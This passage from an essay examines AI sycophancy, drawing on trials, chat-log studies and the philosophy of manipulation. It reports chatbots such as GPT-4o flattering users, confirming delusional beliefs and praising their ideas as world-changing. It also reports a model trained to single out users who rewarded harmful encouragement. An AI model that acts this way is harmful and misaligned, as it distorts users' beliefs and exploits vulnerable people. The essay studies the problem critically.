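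The growing bias may not occur with flattery. The biased algorithm, like the slanted writing assistants, pushed everyone in the same direction. People also learned from the algorithm when it contradicted them, but a flattering assistant rarely contradicts its users.

In the faces task, participants changed their answer on only 0.3% of trials when the model agreed with them, compared with about 4% for people who worked with no partner in a separate experiment. Agreement seems to have stopped people from reconsidering, although these were split-second judgements about faces and the model wasn't designed to agree with them. If the same happens in longer conversations, flattery could keep a belief in place without strengthening it, and a study that measured only whether beliefs grew stronger would miss the effect. The experiments took place in single sessions, and Glickman and Sharot leave open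 how long the learned bias lasts.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a longer trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. They did not vary flattery or measure whether participants' beliefs or views of themselves changed.

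On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

In the most quoted result, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or those who had a lonely month may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule out the second possibility, because loneliness can change during the month.

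Comparing the randomly assigned versions gives only a faint hint that flattery makes users dependent. The text version validated users' feelings in about 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one. Text users also ended up more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But text and voice differ in many other ways. The assigned version also affected how long people talked, so comparing users with equal talking time partly undoes the random assignment. The trial is therefore better evidence that researchers should measure how much people use a chatbot than that flattery makes them dependent on it.

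### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments with paid volunteers are unlikely to capture rare but serious cases. To look for these in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about the world, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values.

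A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are or what they do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation could have such an effect. The potential for "reality distortion" has four levels:

- none, if the assistant gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings;
- mild, if it flatters or lets a small factual error pass;
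- moderate, if it validates questionable beliefs or fails to challenge misperceptions;
- severe, if it confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as a match.

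| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Rates this low are sensitive to classifier mistakes. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The second and third figures are probably too low because they count only cases where the evidence appeared in the same conversation, and someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never go back to tell it.

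These figures also don't give the risk per person. If every conversation had the same 0.076% risk, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have about a 53% chance of at least one severe case. The cases are probably concentrated in far fewer users than that would imply, but the researchers did not track people across conversations.

The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

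Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. This is partly because of how the scale is defined, since validating questionable beliefs is one of the grounds for a "moderate" rating. The rarity of fabrication is more informative, because invented information could also lead to a "severe" rating. It suggests that making assistants more factual would leave much of the problem unsolved, as in the simulations where a chatbot misled users with true facts alone.

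In most groups of such conversations, the distortion escalated. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it. In about 50 cases that the researchers summarised together, users came to believe in conspiracies or similar stories and appeared to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most said they still believed the story, and few expressed regret.

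Users' ratings also suggest that many didn't see a problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations where users had acted against their own values got a lower share, probably because many of these users had recognised the mistake. However, people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they may give a thumbs-up without thinking about the assistant's influence at all.

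In the same sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This trend is across all rated conversations, so it doesn't show that individual users got worse. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating it, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues point out that it unfolded over several months, which the releases alone can't explain.

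### Chat logs from people with delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead studied a few severe cases in detail. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

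The team drew up 28 categories and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message against the relevant ones. Six of the categories counted as sycophancy, including praise, dismissing counterevidence and attributing great importance to the user's ideas. One chatbot called a user's thought "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and, averaging across participants, more than 70% in another. Both figures overstate flattery, in the sense of undeserved approval, because one of the six categories is simply summarising what the user has said, which good listeners also do. That category alone covered 36.3% of chatbot messages. The claims of great importance, which appeared in 37.5% of messages, are much harder to defend.

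The automatic labels were moderately reliable. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. Human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar measure. Two researchers also read all 133 messages that the model had flagged as containing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82. The model's percentages for other categories are therefore best read as rough estimates.

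Moore and colleagues also found that after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. The researchers acknowledge that such statements may keep people talking, but may also occur mainly in conversations with people who were already absorbed.

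There was no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations without becoming deluded. If GPT-4o flattered those people in 70% of its messages too, a high rate of flattery would not distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. But in the logs, chatbots did repeatedly support and extend the beliefs of people in serious trouble, over thousands of messages.

### Case reports and lawsuits

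Case reports and lawsuits provide similar evidence of what can happen. Moore and colleagues cite a detailed report on one patient and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. They also cite seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that include dependency, delusions and suicide. The allegations are one side's account, and doctors' notes often depend on what the patient or family reported.

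These cases are serious enough to justify precautions, but they don't show how common such harm is. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people used chatbots in the same way without being harmed, and nobody reports harmless use to a doctor or a court. General collections of chats cover ordinary use, but *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions, argues that they miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics typical of vulnerable users.

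### Why logs can't isolate the effect of flattery

People often have the beginnings of a problem before they turn to the chatbot. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, write for hours and make grand claims. A chatbot that tends to agree will give that person grander praise than it gives someone who asks about a recipe. The log will then show a lot of flattery followed by a delusion, even if the delusion would have developed anyway. Delusions involving technology are also older than chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

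An invented example shows how misleading the resulting pattern can be. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users are already becoming ill. Whatever the chatbot does, 50 of them will develop a delusion, and no one else will. The chatbot extravagantly praises 80% of the ill users, because they make extravagant claims, but only 5% of the others.

| | Users | Later deluded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extravagantly praised | 575 | 40 | 7.0% |
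| Not extravagantly praised | 9,425 | 10 | 0.1% |

Delusions are about 66 times as common among the praised users, although praise caused none of them. The same pattern would appear in ten million users, so more logs would not help. It would help to compare people who were equally ill at the start, but transcripts seldom contain enough information to identify them.

Flattery and illness may also act together. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases strengthen each other, especially in vulnerable people. On this account, a delusion might not have developed without both, so it would be a mistake to ask which one caused it. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that such a loop is possible in principle, but the logs are also consistent with an illness that the chatbot merely reflected.

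If the effect of flattery depends on a person's state, trials of the general population can't settle the matter either. Even a sample of 1,364 adults probably includes very few who are close to developing a delusion, so a severe effect on those few would hardly change the averages.

Sudden changes to a model could provide better evidence, because they affect users regardless of their state of mind. OpenAI released a more flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, and most users had not chosen the change. A company with access to the logs could compare the same people's messages before, during and after that period, although a few days may be too short for delusions to develop.

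A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence still. A developer that plans to make its assistant less flattering could introduce the change for a random half of its users first, then compare the two groups' beliefs and well-being over the following months. This would avoid the ethical problem of giving people who may be becoming ill a more flattering assistant than they would otherwise have.

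## What separates manipulation from other influence

Better trials could show how much flattery changes people, but not whether it manipulates them, because that depends on how the change comes about. Robert Noggle's survey of the philosophical debate, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), separates the question of which kinds of influence count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Philosophers have mostly answered both questions with people in mind, and flattery between people is a good test of their answers.

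Suppose Daniel runs a small company and has just written a novel. Marta works for him and wants a promotion. She finds the novel dull but tells him it is brilliant. He believes her, likes her more and promotes her.

### Flattery, tact and encouragement

In *Flattery*, Eylon and Heyd (2008) describe a flatterer as someone who praises another person to win that person's favour. They compare flattery with bribery, which is usually an open deal. A gold coin keeps its value whatever the briber's motives, but a flatterer's compliment loses its value as a compliment, so they call it counterfeit.

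This applies even when the praise is true. Suppose the novel is excellent and Marta knows it, but she would have praised a dull one just as warmly. Her compliment is accurate, but it gives Daniel no information about the book. Approval from an assistant that approves of everyone is no evidence for the same reason. Praise can also be flattery because it comes at the wrong moment. Listing someone's degrees and awards is normal when introducing a public lecture but ingratiating at a private dinner.

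Flatterers seek other favours besides promotions. Eylon and Heyd distinguish the manipulative flatterer, who coolly pursues an advantage, from the obsequious one, who wants attention or friendship from someone more powerful and may half believe his own compliments.

Tact can look similar. If Marta avoids mentioning the dull chapters because Daniel has just come from a funeral, she too is managing his feelings, and it works only if he doesn't notice. But she does it to spare him embarrassment, whereas a flatterer uses the same sensitivity for her own ends. Eylon and Heyd add that even a knowingly false compliment may be politeness or tact if the speaker has no ulterior motive.

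Encouragement, unlike flattery, helps the other person improve. Daniel's friend Tom might tell him that the opening of his draft is good and that the rest will work if he cuts it by a third. This is partly a claim about the future, which Daniel can help make true through his own effort. If Tom instead told him that the present draft was brilliant, Daniel would lose his reason to write another.

About 1,900 years ago, the Greek writer Plutarch wrote an essay on this problem, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend"). He admits that the two are hard to tell apart, since friends also praise us and give us pleasure. His test is whether someone's help is honourable and meant to do us good, or meant only to please us. A friend criticizes real mistakes, and Plutarch compares this criticism to honey, which stings a sore but cleans it. Clever flatterers know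 this and pretend to be frank too.

Tom could also exaggerate Daniel's talent to keep him writing. That praise would be false but kindly meant, and harder to classify than Marta's.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential account of manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, which is mainly about online platforms. In their view, manipulation is covert and exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. Influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

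Marta's praise meets both conditions, because Daniel takes it for an honest opinion and it works through his vanity. Secrecy matters because he could discount her praise if he knew her motive, as he would a salesman's enthusiasm. The second condition excludes most tact, which is often hidden but seldom exploits a weakness to steer a decision.

The usual counterexamples are overt tactics such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. If Marta sighed every day that a decent employer would have promoted her by now, Daniel would know what she was doing, but many people would still call it manipulation.

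Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that such tactics belong in other categories. If Daniel can't resist the sighing, Marta has coerced him. If he could resist but gives in, he has acted on a bad reason, like someone who eats a cake he had meant to refuse. This reply is consistent, but it puts a guilt trip in the same category as an honest but weak argument. The sighing works by making Daniel feel guiltier than he should, which seems to be what people object to when they call it manipulative.

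Others argue that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones. This fits Marta, who poses as an honest reader, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since he wants them to know what he is after.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

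Many philosophers have thought that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, meaning the abilities people use to assess their beliefs, weigh their options and act on their conclusions. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers several senses of "bypass or subvert" and looks for a counterexample to each version of the view.

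- **Bypassing reason altogether.** A politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. His plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he shares their values.
- **Disturbing it, for instance by causing fear.** A doctor wants a patient to refuse a treatment, so he says truthfully that 10% of patients die, not that 90% survive. He doesn't upset her thinking but exploits a bias she already has.
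- **Preventing it from serving the person's own aims.** A man stands to inherit from a cousin who thinks life would be pointless without God. He gives the cousin the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that they will lead to suicide, and they do. The cousin reasoned correctly from his own beliefs.
- **Preventing it from finding the reasons there really are.** Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you nothing but sound arguments and sensible advice until then. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie.

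In the last example, you heard only good arguments and did well to follow them. Gorin thinks you could still reasonably feel manipulated if you later read about the plan in the man's journal. He concludes that people can manipulate others with good reasons if they care only whether those reasons work.

The example isn't decisive. You would have believed that the man was helping you for your own sake, and a defender of the reason-based account could call this false belief the subversion. Gorin answers that you had good grounds to trust the man and, because he never told the lie, no real reason to distrust him. That makes your trust reasonable, but your belief about his motives would still have been false.

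Massimo Renzo's version of the reason-based account avoids some of these problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, manipulators use their target's ability to reason and deliberately make it fall short. A person can fall short by doing the wrong thing or doing the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view, if Marta deserves the promotion but Daniel gives it to her because she praised his book, she has manipulated him even though he made a good decision.

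### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) observes that manipulation is common among friends and relatives, even those who would never steal from or assault one another. He argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defines manipulating people as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards.

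Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* is the classic case. He gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and unjustified suspicion and rage. Marta likewise gives Daniel a false belief and more pride than the novel deserves. The theory also covers flatterers who never lie, such as someone who talks about the one good chapter until the author feels like a genius.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it "influencer-centered". On this account, a reader with poor taste who thinks the novel is brilliant doesn't manipulate Daniel by saying so, even though he ends up with the same false belief.

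Supporters of this approach disagree about Tom's kindly exaggeration. Tom tries to give Daniel a belief that Tom himself thinks is false, so on Noggle's account he manipulates Daniel. Anne Barnhill adds the condition that the influence makes people fall short in ways that are typically not in their interest. Tom's exaggeration may not meet this condition if it helps Daniel write a better book.

The trickery account has trouble explaining how tactics can be manipulative when they needn't involve any faulty belief or feeling. If Marta charms Daniel until he wants to please her, his liking for her may be appropriate, because she has been good company. Nagging raises the same problem, since the person who gives in may understand the situation fully.

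### Pressure short of force

Nagging and sulking work because they make refusal unpleasant. In an early account of manipulation as pressure, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. She hasn't persuaded him that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't forced him either, because he could have refused.

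Treating manipulation as pressure explains emotional blackmail and peer pressure well, but it doesn't explain Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello, or Marta's praise, which Daniel could have ignored without consequence. Some flattery does exert pressure. If Marta tells Daniel that he is the only manager who treats people fairly and then asks for a promotion, refusing would seem to prove her wrong about him.

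Pressure isn't always manipulative. A friend who says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding makes it harder to stay away, but she also gives you a good reason to go.

Most philosophers who discuss pressure consider it only one form of manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Vanity is such a weakness, so his definition covers flattery. But it doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

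Noggle's recent answer, which he includes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that trickery and pressure both work by causing mistakes. Trickery causes a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure makes people act against their better judgement. He acknowledges that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone. A father who buys the phone to get some peace may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the price.

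### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* argues that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". On his account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reason to do so. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan in great detail. His *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true.

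This account works best for true praise given to win favour. Marta would have called the novel brilliant whatever its quality, so she is indifferent even if she happens to be right. The man in Gorin's example is also indifferent, because he gave sound advice only to win your trust.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that trickery accounts wrongly treat a side effect as the manipulator's aim. Marta praises the dull book to get a promotion, and would have been just as happy to praise a good one. A defender of the trickery account could answer that Daniel's false belief is more than a side effect, because Marta uses it to get promoted. That answer seems right, but it doesn't help with true praise, where Daniel's belief about the book is correct.

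The indifference account may count too much as manipulation. People dress up for a job interview to make a good impression, although one smart outfit reveals little about how they will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulation, and it seems to be a problem for Klenk too. Hugging a crying friend seems to be another, since the hug is meant to comfort her, not to give her reasons to feel better. Klenk could call both harmless manipulation, but few people would use the word that way.

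### Where the accounts disagree about flattery

The table shows whether Marta manipulates Daniel in three situations.

| Account | She gives false praise, and he believes it | She gives true praise to win his favour | She makes him feel guilty, and he knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, if he can't see her motive and she plays on his vanity | No |
| Subverting reason | Yes | Only if it makes him act for the wrong reason | Yes, if guilt clouds his judgement |
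| Trickery | Yes | Not about the novel, but perhaps about her motive | Yes, if she exaggerates his guilt |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she is trying to show him a real reason |

Ordinary flattery is manipulation on every account except the pressure account, which was never meant to cover every kind of manipulation. The accounts differ on true praise. An accurate compliment may do nothing wrong to Daniel's thinking, so it may not be manipulation if manipulation consists in what happens to his thinking. But it can still be manipulation if that consists in how Marta chooses her words, because the compliment is then accurate only by luck.

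Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined at all. One of them, Shlomo Cohen, reviews the failed attempts in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) and prefers to compare each case with typical examples of manipulation. On his view, an influence is more manipulative the more features it shares with those examples, such as exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency or having effects the target doesn't want. No single feature is necessary, and there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

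Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether influence of that kind is objectionable. This works well for flattery. Daniel might object that he now believes something false, or that Marta never cared whether it was true. Either complaint can be justified even if philosophers never agree on a definition of manipulation.

### Flattery that the target sees through

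The hardest case for the hidden-influence account is flattery that people recognise and enjoy anyway. Suppose Daniel knows that Marta wants a promotion and would praise anything he wrote. Whether she manipulates him depends on what he enjoys and how the praise affects him.

Daniel may enjoy the attention without believing the praise. Eylon and Heyd quote George Bernard Shaw's remark that what really flatters a man is "that you think him worth flattering". Daniel is then pleased by the fact that he is important enough to flatter. If he doesn't change his opinion of the novel or his plans for the promotion, Marta has tried to manipulate him and failed. Only she has a false belief, because she thinks her praise of the book has impressed him.

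Daniel may also dismiss the praise and still be changed by it. A month later he may think better of the novel, or of Marta, than he otherwise would have, without knowing why. The experiments on insincere praise described earlier suggest this can happen. He is aware of the flattery but not of its effect, so part of the influence is still hidden from him.

The second condition of the hidden-influence account is that the influence targets a person's weaknesses. Without it, nearly everything might seem to count as manipulation, since people rarely know all the causes of their opinions. Sunny weather could also have improved Daniel's view of his novel, but it doesn't target anyone's weaknesses. Marta's praise targets his vanity, so the account's defenders can class it as manipulation without including the weather.

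In the most difficult version, Daniel knows that Marta is flattering him and notices that he is softening, and he still promotes her over a better candidate. On the hidden-influence account, this can't be manipulation because nothing is hidden. On Rudinow's definition it is manipulation because Marta plays on a weakness, and on Klenk's it is because she doesn't care about reasons.

Whether Marta manipulated Daniel probably depends on what he thinks of his own reaction. If he is happy to give a promotion in exchange for praise, the deal is as open as a bribe, and he is corrupt rather than manipulated. But if he wishes praise didn't affect him, tries to resist it and gives in, he resembles someone worn down by nagging, and it seems natural to say that Marta manipulated him. If so, manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be.

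People can also be wrong when they think they have seen through a flatterer. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Decius says that Caesar is most flattered when told that he hates flatterers. Someone who is proud of resisting compliments can fall for a compliment about that. Eylon and Heyd write that a skilful flatterer may be impossible to detect, so only people who distrust all praise are safe. But those people can't accept sincere praise either, or the friendship that often comes with it.

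### When manipulation is wrong

Calling something manipulation usually implies criticism, but few philosophers make wrongness part of the definition. Allen Wood argues for defining the word by facts about what someone did, then asking whether those facts justify condemning the act. Some manipulation seems justified, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden.

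One way to explain such cases is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it but other reasons can outweigh that one. On this view, the interrogator should use an honest method if it would work equally well. Another explanation is that manipulation is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong but may find nothing wrong with it at all. For example, nobody needs an excuse for misleading an opponent in a game or stirring an audience's emotions in a play. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas, holding that some manipulation isn't wrong in any way and the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it.

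Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad". In his view, using non-rational means to calm people's insecurities so that they find it easier to deal with others is manipulation. Much everyday kindness would then be manipulative but harmless.

Tom's exaggeration of Daniel's talent is a borderline case. It might help Daniel finish a better draft, but it might also lead him to give up years of evenings because of an estimate Tom knew was false. Honest encouragement carries less of this risk. If telling Daniel that the opening works would motivate him just as well, Tom has a good reason to say that instead.

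Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it can't be the only one, because people often object to manipulation that was meant to benefit them and did. Many philosophers therefore appeal to autonomy, the ability to run one's life by one's own judgement. Others say manipulators treat people as devices to operate. In Claudia Mills's phrase, they use reasons as "causal levers". This fits Marta, who says whatever will get her promoted.

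Eylon and Heyd think flattery also does more specific damage by giving people a false picture of themselves and an imitation of friendship in place of the real thing. They contrast this view, which they trace to Plato, with the milder one of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas thought most flattery was a minor sin because the flatterer only wants to please, avoid trouble or get something he needs. He thought it was more serious when it encourages sin, aims to injure someone or, even unintentionally, gives someone an opportunity to sin.

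Influence can also do harm without being manipulation. Suppose a friend with poor taste tells Daniel that the novel will make him rich, and Daniel gives up his company to write full time. The friend believed what he said and was trying to give Daniel a good reason, so on most of these accounts he didn't manipulate Daniel. That doesn't make Daniel any better off, and the friend may still deserve blame for giving confident advice about something he knew little about.

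### The right to choose flattery

Perhaps Daniel wants flattery. He writes for pleasure, hears enough criticism at work and would like his friends to tell him his novels are wonderful. Adults are allowed to spend their money on horoscopes, so it seems patronising to tell him he can't enjoy some undeserved praise.

Sarah Buss's work supports this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation doesn't usually take away people's ability to choose. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, because some of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves behaviour we could fairly call manipulative.

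Eylon and Heyd would not accept courtship as an example of flattery. They argue that lovers who exaggerate believe what they say, at least in a sense, and want a relationship between equals. Even if that is right, Buss's general point holds, because people also welcome other kinds of non-rational influence.

One reply is that people can consent only to what they know about. A theatre audience has agreed to let the actors play on its emotions, but Daniel did not agree to anything when he mistook Marta's praise for an honest opinion. If he had known it was flattery, it might not have pleased him in the same way. People can therefore consent more easily to flattery they see through than to flattery that changes what they believe.

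Daniel could get around this by asking his friends never to criticise his novels. He would have agreed to the policy without knowing which compliments were sincere, much as someone can say that he would love a surprise party one day. This seems to be real consent, at least at first. But if years of praise convince him that he is a great writer, he may forget why his friends never criticise him. Flattery would then have distorted the judgement he uses to decide whether he still wants the policy.

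Another reply is that false beliefs can stop people from reaching goals they have chosen for themselves, and it is plausible to call this a loss of autonomy even if nobody has limited their choices. Undeserved praise gets in Daniel's way if he wants to write a good novel, but not if he only wants a pleasant hobby, in which case this reply has little force.

Choosing flattery appeals to people partly because they assume the alternative is harsh criticism. Plutarch didn't accept that these were the only options. He thought badly timed blame hurts people and drives them towards flatterers, and that frankness needs good manners. Many people who say they want flattery might be content with a friend who was kind and honest.

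Daniel can give consent only for himself. When he promotes Marta for praising his novel, a better-qualified colleague who never agreed to the arrangement loses the promotion. Eylon and Heyd likewise point out that flatterers can disadvantage other people by gaining undeserved grades or promotions. Similarly, if flattery convinces the man who quarrelled with his sister that he has nothing to apologise for, she loses an apology she may deserve, however much he enjoyed the praise.

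Harm to other people is a reason to object to flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattery was manipulation. An honest friend who wrongly took the brother's side could also keep the sister from getting her apology. Harm to others does limit what the right to choose flattery can justify. Daniel may ask his friends to admire novels that nobody else will read, but he can't waive his colleagues' claim to a fair decision.

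## Whether a tool can manipulate without intending to

Marta flattered Daniel about his novel because she wanted a promotion. An AI assistant that calls the novel brilliant may not want anything, yet Daniel can end up with the same inflated opinion of the book. Most accounts of manipulation describe someone with an aim. For instance, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as the *use* of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, which implies that somebody is using the technology.

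Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intention and conclude that only people manipulate. Some researchers count a system as manipulative if it behaves as though it intended its effect on the user. Others argue that manipulation does not require intention at all. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that responsible development depends on an appropriate definition. A developer who thinks that manipulation has to be hidden will try to make an assistant more transparent, while one who thinks that it consists in indifference to reasons will change how the assistant chooses its replies.

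### Only people manipulate

A company can be to blame for manipulating people through an AI model, just as a shopkeeper is to blame for rigging his scales. Suppose a company instructs its assistant to praise users' work until they buy a subscription. The company has an aim, picks a method and hides it from users, so it manipulates them whether or not the model has intentions.

The best reason to hold that only people manipulate is that only people and organisations can be held responsible for what they do. A company could say "the AI manipulated him" to shift blame onto something that can't apologise or pay compensation.

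In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, the philosophers Eisikovits and Turner use Aristotle's distinction between obsequious people, who agree with everyone to be pleasant, and flatterers, who do it for gain. They class the AI as obsequious and the companies that profit from it as flatterers. This rightly assigns the financial interest to the companies, but an obsequious person still wants to please, so the comparison implies an aim that the model may not have. It also assumes too much about the companies' motives, since the evidence on training suggests neglect more than a plan to flatter.

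If only people can manipulate, and nobody at the company wanted users to be flattered, then no manipulation took place, even if the assistant changed users' beliefs exactly as Marta would have. That is hard to accept, because unplanned flattery is probably the usual case. The comparison with scales also leaves out how people treat assistants. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, opens with a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, an AI that listens patiently and reminds her of her worth when she doubts herself. Because she trusts the AI, its words can influence her in a way that a pair of scales could not, even though her trust doesn't give it any aims.

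### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies manipulation that no designer intended. It describes four features on which definitions of manipulation differ and discusses how researchers could measure each one, but it doesn't propose a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decision to the things it affects and on to its reward. If a path to the reward passes through something, the system has an incentive to control that thing. For an assistant trained on ratings, the path looks like this:

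reply → the rater's opinion of the reply → rating → reward

The assistant's reward depends on a person's opinion, so the assistant has an incentive to change that opinion by any method that works. Carroll and colleagues mention the suggestion that models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because a confident tone persuades raters.

An incentive to flatter doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, since it may have had too little training to learn that flattery is rewarded. A model can flatter even without an incentive, by imitating human text that contains flattery. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole training set-up, including the data. They add that systems trained to maximise reward over a long period have more opportunity to manipulate. For example, a recommender might make someone addicted over hundreds of videos, though it couldn't with one.

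They use *intent* to mean that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. The definition is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents, such as a flattering reply that a system produces by chance while trying things at random during training. The model that Williams and colleagues trained was systematic, because it picked out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement.

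*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could measure it by asking people directly, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to report an influence. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, though even designers don't fully understand large models.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They say people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither category fits a user who recognises flattery, wishes it had no effect on him and becomes overconfident anyway. He could close the app, so he hasn't been coerced, and nobody has given him a good reason to be more confident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the concepts of incentives, intent and covertness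 to European law, is more cautious, treating covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. It cites an experiment in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. An ordinary flattering assistant is a borderline case under this definition because developers don't keep secret that training rewarded it for approval, but few users have that in mind when they ask for advice.

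The last feature is *harm*. On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Comparing users before and after a conversation isn't enough, because people change anyway and many changes are good. Researchers also have to decide what "without it" means, since a user might otherwise have asked a less flattering assistant, a frank friend or nobody. The same choice arose in the experiments on quarrels.

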